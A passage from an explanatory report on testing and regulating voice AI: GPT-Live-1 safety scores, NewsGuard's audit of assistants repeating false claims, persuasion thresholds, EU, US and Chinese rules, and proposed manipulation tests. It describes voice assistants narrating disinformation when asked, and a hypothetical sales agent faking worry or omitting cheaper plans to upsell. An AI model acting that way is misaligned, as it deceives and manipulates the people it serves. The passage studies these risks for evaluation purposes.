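OpenAI says that behaviour around voice cloning and impersonation already complied with its policies by default, and that later rounds of red teaming confirmed that its fixes for other problems worked. Without scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-Live-1 refuses to identify speakers more or less reliably than GPT-4o did.

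The scored tests used two sets of prompts. One came from recordings that users had agreed to share. For the other, OpenAI wrote difficult cases based on its safety policies and converted them to speech. Higher scores are better:

| Category | Advanced Voice Mode, user prompts | GPT-Live-1, user prompts | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
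| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

GPT-Live-1 improved in most categories, but the comparison favours it because OpenAI built the user set around cases in which the older models hadn't given ideal responses. That bias makes its lower score for emotional reliance more worrying. OpenAI says the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't give the number of prompts, and the test may have been too small to detect a real decline. If the two models' scores came from separate samples, a drop of that size would miss significance with fewer than about 270 prompts in each.

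The score for emotional reliance rose sharply on the synthetic prompts. OpenAI notes that user prompts often include longer histories, more ambiguity and persistent attempts to steer the model. A system could therefore respond well to a clear statement of dependence and still encourage dependence over many friendly conversations.

OpenAI says that for the user-prompt test it transcribed the recordings, generated the model's response and then graded it, but it doesn't make clear whether the model received the audio or only the transcript. If the model received only the transcript, the test couldn't detect mistakes caused by the user's tone. The synthetic test did use audio. Neither set represents ordinary use, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 18% of real conversations go wrong.

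### Safeguards during a call

While someone talks to GPT-Live-1, software checks both sides of the conversation. If it detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on screen or end the call. Other monitors can end calls about biological or chemical threats. OpenAI also adapted ChatGPT's self-harm support, including crisis helpline details, for voice conversations. Parents can block a teenager's access to voice, and OpenAI may notify parents with linked accounts if the teenager shows signs of suicidal intent.

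These safeguards have to act quickly because a listener hears the start of a sentence before the system has finished it. The GPT-Live card gives no figures for how quickly they act, how much they miss or how many harmless calls they cut off. The red teamers tested the models with the system-level safeguards switched off, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses in a model but doesn't show how well the complete product protects people.

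The product has also changed since the July tests, which used GPT-Live-1 with OpenAI's own models, as in ChatGPT. In September, OpenAI let other companies build phone agents on GPT-Live-1 with their own instructions on tone and pace and, optionally, another developer's text model. The announcement includes no safety results for these combinations. A renewal agent built on a different text model could behave differently from the system tested in July.

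Companies can also give their agents new voices. According to OpenAI's guide to custom voices, any API customer can create one for GPT-Live from a written description, without a consent recording. Only eligible customers can copy a voice from a recording, and the speaker must read a consent statement aloud. The rules forbid imitating named people and using children's voices, and they require companies to tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated. One of the guide's examples is a "calm, reassuring" voice for customer support, but the broadband provider could just as easily ask for a worried one. Testing only ChatGPT's preset voices would therefore not be enough.

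### What Google publishes

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) gives results for three capability tests but no safety scores. It lists policies on subjects such as hate speech, dangerous content and medical advice, and describes the kinds of safety evaluation Google carried out. It refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Flash Live is based on, for risks and safeguards.

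Google DeepMind did not assess Flash Live separately for the most severe risks. It had found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model, did not reach any of its critical capability levels (the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous), and concluded that Flash Live was unlikely to reach them either. This reasoning works well for dangers that depend on knowledge, such as help with weapons. It is less convincing for manipulation, because a less knowledgeable system with a warm voice might influence people more than a more capable one that only produces text.

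Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) relies on similar reasoning for translation and transcription models, where persuasion is a smaller concern. It also lists as a limitation that the translator's voice may shift after a long pause. OpenAI, by contrast, treated unplanned voice changes in GPT-4o as a safety risk and measured how well it caught them.

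These cards don't cover Google's newest conversational models. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) announced two in September, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a separate card for them.

### Repeating false claims

Outsiders can test a finished product without the developer's cooperation. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes how NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested three voice assistants with 20 false claims about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation. Testers raised each claim with a neutral prompt that asked whether it was true, a leading prompt that assumed it was, and a malicious prompt that asked for a script presenting it as fact.

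The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* gives the breakdown by prompt type. The figures show how often each assistant repeated the false claim:

| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Leading | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Malicious | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| All 60 prompts | 22% | 23% | 0% |

(NewsGuard's opening sentence swaps the malicious-prompt figures for ChatGPT and Gemini, but its totals fit the table.)

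The assistants rarely gave a false answer to someone who sincerely asked about a claim. The high figures come from requests to produce disinformation, such as a radio segment claiming that the children of Ukrainian oligarchs had died in a fire at a Swiss ski resort. The results are therefore much better evidence of whether a propagandist could use the assistants than of whether the assistants mislead their own users.

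With 20 claims per prompt type, the difference between 50% and 45% is a single answer. Alexa+'s perfect score is also less certain than it looks. When a test finds no failures, a rough upper limit for the true failure rate is:

upper limit = 3 / number of trials

For the malicious prompts, this gives 3 out of 20, or 15%. Alexa+ still did clearly better than the other two on these prompts. Amazon credited its partnerships with news organisations and its other safeguards. NewsGuard says in its summary that access to accurate news can prevent false claims, but the audit didn't compare the same assistant with and without that access. An assistant may also refuse to narrate a hoax because it has a rule against such requests.

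The audit did not test the same claims in text, so it can't show whether speaking makes an assistant more likely to repeat falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, but it used a different set of claims. Blachez and colleagues published their results in February 2026, before GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came out, so newer versions may answer differently.

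### Thresholds for persuasion

A developer can restrict any model whose persuasive ability crosses a set threshold. In 2024, OpenAI's procedure for assessing severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covered persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI would not release a model that scored "high" in any category until safeguards brought the score down to "medium".

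GPT-4o scored low in every risk category except persuasion, where its text scored just above the threshold for medium, which made its overall rating medium. By the time of GPT-Live-1, persuasion was no longer a tracked category, and the categories were biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. There is a reasonable case for this, because it is hard to say how much a model must shift people's attitudes to count as dangerous, and rules about use can address harms that fall far short of a catastrophe.

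The main objection to rules about use is that they take effect after release and depend on someone noticing the misuse, which is hard when each customer hears only their own calls. A threshold requires the developer to measure persuasion before release.

Google DeepMind took the opposite course in September 2025 and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. An agent that persuades thousands of customers to buy slightly overpriced broadband would probably fall below that level. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be a risk, but made no commitments about them because it thought the capability was too poorly understood.

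Whether a model passes a given threshold also depends on how hard testers try to make it persuasive. GPT-5's uneven results in Chen and colleagues' text experiments suggest that the same model could pass or fail depending on its instructions, so testers should try several sets of instructions and use the highest reliable result.

### Testing for manipulation

A persuasion score doesn't show whether the system was honest, so manipulation needs its own tests. These should be run with instructions to manipulate, to measure capability, and without them, to measure propensity. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics under conditions close to both, but they studied typed chat, and their list of tactics did not include tone of voice.

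Published speech tests cover only parts of this. OpenAI's 2024 experiment measured how much a voice changed political preferences, but did not separate honest influence from manipulation. Heiding and colleagues measured how people responded to recorded scam calls, which is evidence of capability. OpenAI's red teamers looked for scams and manipulation in GPT-Live-1, but OpenAI published no rates. Neither the OpenAI cards nor the Gemini 3.1 Flash Live card reports how often a voice model manipulates listeners without being told to.

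Testers could adapt the text method by giving the renewal agent a modest sales target and recording its calls. Reviewers would check the transcripts for false urgency and important omissions, such as failing to mention the cheaper plan. Other reviewers would listen for worry or disappointment in the agent's voice when the customer hesitates. They should also hear calls in which the customer agrees at once, because an agent that always sounds worried may just have a badly designed voice. Worry that appears mainly when a sale is at risk is better evidence of manipulation.

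### What a sufficient test would contain

Testers can find obvious faults cheaply with recordings and simulated callers. To support a claim that the renewal agent is safe, they would also need live conversations with people who have something to lose. They could give participants money to spend on one of several realistic plans and let them keep what is left. The agent should have the same voice, instructions, text model and safeguards as the one customers will hear.

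Software would randomly assign each participant to an agent with an ordinary sales target, an agent told to sell as much as it can, or an agent that only gives information. The first would show what the agent tends to do (its propensity), the second would show what it can do when pushed to sell (its capability), and the third would serve as the control. After the call, participants would state the price they had agreed to and the cheapest plan available. If the ordinary agent's customers were more likely than the control group to choose an unsuitable plan or fail to name the cheapest one, that would indicate a problem with the agent, even if those customers said they were satisfied.

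The test should cover several of the voices the company plans to use, especially the warmest. Participants should differ in age and accent, and some should call from noisy places, because an agent that mishears "don't renew" can do as much harm as a manipulative one. Some calls should last 20 minutes or more, and some participants should talk to the agent repeatedly over several weeks, because trust and dependence take time to develop.

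Researchers need a separate sample of vulnerable people. If 5% of customers are recently bereaved or have trouble following a fast conversation, a test with 1,000 participants would include only about 50 of them. If 10% of those 50 had harmful outcomes, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. Recruiting 400 would reduce it to about 3. Researchers would have to get informed consent, let people stop at any time and protect them from real financial loss. For some groups, such as people in a mental health crisis, a realistic test might be unethical, and researchers would have to rely on carefully monitored use instead.

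In a follow-up a month later, testers would show participants all the plans side by side and ask whether they would make the same choice. They would also ask those who had talked to the agent repeatedly whether they now preferred it to people they used to consult. Testers can't answer either question from the final minutes of a call, since a customer may not regret his choice until the first bill arrives.

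A test has to be large enough to detect rare failures. To show that a serious failure happens in fewer than one call in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent calls with no failures. At ten minutes each, those calls would take 500 hours and cost $10,000 if participants were paid $20 an hour. Recruitment, longer calls, reviewers and support for vulnerable participants would add to the cost, but a large developer could afford it.

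The developer should publish its pass mark before the test and let outside researchers run at least part of it. It should also report how often the safeguards were triggered, how quickly they worked and how many harmless calls they ended. A company that later changes the agent's voice, sales target or text model would have to repeat the parts of the test that the change could affect.

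## Laws and technical standards for voice systems

The laws described here ban a few practices, require companies to tell people certain things, or require consent before a call. None of them requires the broadband provider to measure how strongly its renewal agent influences customers.

The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law whose duties start in stages. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved several of the dates, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). With the changes in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the timetable for voice systems is:

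| Start date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation and on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people about AI conversations, emotion recognition and deepfakes; duty to mark synthetic audio from new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Duty to mark synthetic audio from systems already on the market before August; ban on AI-generated intimate and child abuse material, including audio |
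| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for emotion recognition systems that the Act permits but classes as high-risk |

### Harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
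2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's examples of such techniques include messages played too quietly for listeners to notice and background audio that makes them anxious. The ban doesn't require intent to harm, and it also covers systems that picked up manipulative techniques from their training data. It can apply even when people know they are being influenced, if they can't resist it. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants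 the bans interpreted narrowly.

The renewal agent that fakes worry about the customer's connection probably meets the second condition and may meet the third. It probably doesn't meet the fourth, which requires significant harm, because the customer pays only a few extra euros a month for broadband. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm and doesn't list sounding resigned as a vulnerability.

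Ordinary consumer law is more likely to apply to an agent that never mentions a cheaper plan. The Commission notes that consumer law still applies in full to AI systems, and the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already forbids traders from omitting information that customers need to make an informed decision. A trader using such an agent could break that rule without causing significant harm.

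The Omnibus ban on intimate material applies when a system produces realistic audio of an identifiable person engaged in sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The maker of a general voice-cloning tool can also violate the ban if the tool lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible.

The EU also published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models in July 2025. Signatories must assess their most powerful models for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes helping someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The code's description of this risk specifically mentions conversations of several turns, but not speech.

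A few months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it signed the code, which commits it to assessing a closely related risk. But signatories set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A company that only builds a phone agent on someone else's model has no duties under the code.

### Emotion recognition and the call-centre case

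The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data (quoted in Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*). Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their voice. The definition does not cover inferring emotions from written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*.

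The design of a voice system can therefore affect its legal position. An end-to-end model that infers annoyance from a flat tone uses biometric data, while a cascade that infers it from the transcript alone apparently does not. A regulator could still object that the transcript came from a voice.

Recital 18 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, excludes the detection of a raised voice or whispering from emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. It also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. An agent may therefore turn up its volume when a caller whispers, but if it logs the whisper as fear, it is recognising emotion.

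The Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The recital explaining the ban, also on DATUREX, cites the imbalance of power in these settings and the risk of unfair treatment. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* adds that the ban applies to employers who use these systems as well as the companies that supply them, from recruitment to dismissal.

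Suppose the broadband provider buys software that listens to calls and scores how angry each speaker sounds. Its legal position depends on whose voice the software scores:

| | Scoring employees' tone | Scoring customers' tone |
|---|---|---|
| Does the emotion ban apply? | Yes | No, if the system doesn't track employees at the same time |
| Main exceptions | Medical or safety reasons | None needed |
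| Must the company tell the people it scores? | Yes, if an exception applies | Yes |
| Is it a high-risk system from December 2027? | Yes, if an exception applies | Yes |

Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* includes both parts of this example. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that a call centre may also use emotion recognition tools to train individual employees if it doesn't share the results with the HR staff responsible for them.

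The two cases are hard to separate in practice because every call contains both voices. The provider would have to record each speaker on a separate channel and score only the customer's. Even then, a manager could rank employees by how angry their customers sound at the end of a call. That seems to fall outside the ban because the software infers nothing about the employees' own feelings, but an employee could still lose a bonus because of it. Data protection and employment law would still apply.

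If the provider replaces its employees with a voice agent, only the customer's voice remains to be scored. The emotion ban then doesn't stop the agent from detecting that the customer sounds resigned, whether it responds by checking what he wants or by offering him the expensive package.

CMS lists emotion detection in an online language course as another use outside the ban. A tutoring app could therefore check a learner's voice for signs of boredom, even though a school could not.

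The permitted systems face further requirements from December 2027, but the Omnibus exempts many existing products. If a supplier lawfully puts a model of its software on the market before that date, later copies are exempt as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The ban applies to an employer even if its software reads emotions accurately. Accuracy matters for the permitted systems because poor accuracy is one of the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

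### Telling people that a voice is artificial

Since 2 August 2026, companies that supply conversational AI in the EU have had to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* sets out the other duties. Suppliers must add machine-readable marks to synthetic content, and companies that use AI must disclose deepfakes and tell people when emotion recognition is used on them.

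On the renewal call, the agent would have to make clear that it is an AI, because its voice could pass for a person's. If the software also infers emotions from the customer's voice, the provider has to tell him. If the voice copies a real employee's, the provider will probably also have to disclose that it is a deepfake. None of these notices would cover the agent's sales target or what it does with his emotions.

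The mark in the audio won't help the customer during the call, since only software can detect it, and it may not survive the phone line. The Omnibus gave suppliers of older systems four extra months to add marks but did not delay the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, audio in circulation before August needs no mark.

The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated 20 July, so companies had less than two weeks to study the detailed guidance before the duties began. It states that the guidelines will apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

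Which authority supervises a system depends on who built it. Under the amended Act, the EU's AI Office is the sole supervisor of most systems built by the same company as the general-purpose model they run on. This includes ChatGPT's voice mode, which runs on OpenAI's own models. If a separate company builds the renewal agent on OpenAI's model, national authorities would normally supervise it.

The main federal rule in the United States is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this includes voices generated by AI. A company generally needs the recipient's prior consent for such a call, and FCC rules require written consent for sales calls. The caller also has to identify the business responsible. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for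 $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

The ruling does not require companies to disclose that a voice is AI-generated. In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring this disclosure both when a company asks for consent and at the start of each AI-generated call. The statute covers only calls that a company makes, so it does not protect a customer who phones a provider and reaches an AI agent.

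In September 2024 the FCC fined a political consultant $6 million over the calls that imitated President Biden's voice, but the fine was for faking the caller's number, not for the imitated voice. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the statute. A court could therefore disagree with the FCC's 2024 ruling, though it would have to explain why a computer-generated voice isn't artificial.

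### Companion laws

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Its main duties are:

- The operator has to disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human.
- It needs a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to crisis services.
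- If it knows that a user is a minor, it has to remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI.

Users harmed by a violation can sue. The law exempts chatbots that only provide customer service, so the renewal agent falls outside it. It also exempts stand-alone smart speakers whose voice assistants neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. An older speaker that sets timers would qualify, but one that remembers its owner's troubles and asks about them the next evening might not.

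China's rules on humanlike interaction services took effect in July 2026. The draft the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law. It covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, by voice or in other forms. Companies could not design these services to replace users' social lives or create dependence. They would have had to remind users to take a break after two hours and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

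Reminding people that a companion is an AI may do little against dependence, because most users already know. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people who knew they had typed to an AI were more willing to choose an AI next time than people who had typed to a person were. A break after two or three hours at least interrupts a long session, but researchers would have to assign breaks at random to find out whether they reduce dependence. China's draft ban on designing for dependence addresses the problem more directly but is harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to show that a warm voice serves to keep users talking and not just to be pleasant.

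### Does disclosure protect people?

People dislike the idea of AI trying to persuade them, but they may agree to talk to it anyway. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. Software randomly decided whether the description mentioned a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. Participants gave their reactions on scales from 1 to 7. The average differences were:

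| Reaction | AI instead of a human, US | AI instead of a human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
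| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

(An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.)

People found AI outreach less acceptable than human outreach in both countries and thought worse of the organisation behind it, but they were just as willing to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected attempts at persuasion to put people off more when they came from an AI, but found no sign of this. In the UK, the aim of persuading lowered willingness by about 0.43 points with a human campaigner and by only 0.03 with an AI. Britons who usually avoid political conversations also reacted more favourably to the AI when asked whether they would take part, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward.

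The experiment provides only limited evidence about phone calls. Participants read a description of a chatbot but never talked to one, and saying they would take part is easier than doing so. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Experiments with text found that labeling a message as AI-generated made little difference to how persuasive it was. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by an AI. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly whether people were told the author was an AI expert, told it was a human expert, or told nothing about the author. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that typed conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether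 people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

There is less evidence from speech, but it supports the same conclusion. Participants in the phone experiment by Busby and colleagues knew in advance that the caller would be an AI, and their views still moved towards its position on average. The study did not compare them with people who hadn't been told, so it can't show how much persuasion the knowledge prevented.

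A customer can dislike an AI caller and still be persuaded by it. He may think his provider should employ people to make such calls, but still learn from the call that his current plan ends on Friday, which matters to his decision whoever tells him. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasion comes mostly from the claims made. If so, disliking the caller protects him only if it makes him doubt the claims or hang up, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results suggest that he may not hang up.

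Disclosure may affect what people do more than what they believe. If the AI debt collectors did worse because a promise to a machine feels less binding, a customer who knows the agent is an AI might accept its argument and still cancel the next day. This is a guess, because the debt-collection study didn't vary disclosure.

Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them might protect them better than telling them only that it is an AI. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, learning that the aim was to persuade raised people's sense of threat about three to five times as much as learning that the campaigner was an AI. A notice such as "I'm an AI, and I have a target for selling the premium plan" might therefore make customers warier than "I'm an AI" alone. But in the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels helped people identify promoted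 books without clearly reducing how many people chose one.

Telling customers that a voice is an AI is still useful, even if it doesn't help them resist its arguments. They can ask for a person, refuse the call, or avoid reassuring a machine that says it is worried about them. Disclosure can't warn them about voice systems run by criminals, who will leave the notice out.

### Technical standards

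A technical standard gives testers in different companies the same procedure, so that their results are comparable. The main standards bodies have published several documents that bear on voice systems, though some are guidance or reports and not formal standards:

| Body | Document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency | P.800 | How listeners rate speech quality on a five-point scale, which gives a mean opinion score |
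| ITU | P.863 | Software that predicts such scores by comparing transmitted speech with the original |
| ITU | P.85 | How listeners judge synthetic speech, including how pleasant and easy to understand it is |
| ISO/IEC, international standards bodies | 30107-3 | Testing whether a biometric system rejects fakes, such as a recording played to a voice lock |
| ISO/IEC | TR 29119-11 | Guidelines for testing software that uses AI |
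| ISO/IEC | 42001 | How an organisation should manage its AI systems |
| NIST, the US standards institute | AI 600-1 | Managing the risks of generative AI, including emotional attachment and over-reliance |
| NIST | AI 100-4 | Methods of marking and detecting synthetic content, including audio |
| ETSI, a European telecommunications body | GR SAI 011 | Deepfakes that impersonate people in video, audio or text |
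| ETSI | TS 104 223 | Security requirements for AI models and systems |

None of these documents contains a procedure for measuring how much a spoken conversation changes what someone believes or does. P.85 comes closest, because its tests collect people's reactions to a synthetic voice. But a pleasant, clear voice would score well even if the agent frightened the customer into buying an expensive plan. A standard for detecting synthetic speech wouldn't help either, since an agent with an openly artificial voice can still manipulate people.

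The text experiments already provide much of what a standard for spoken persuasion would need. The standard would also have to specify the length of the call, the AI's instructions, and a test of manipulation. The test is harder to settle because experts still disagree about what counts as manipulation.

Standards of this kind take years to write. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 partly because the supporting standards were late, and those standards cover more familiar subjects such as accuracy and record-keeping. Until there is a standard for testing persuasion, two companies could run completely different tests and both report that they had tested their agents for harmful influence.
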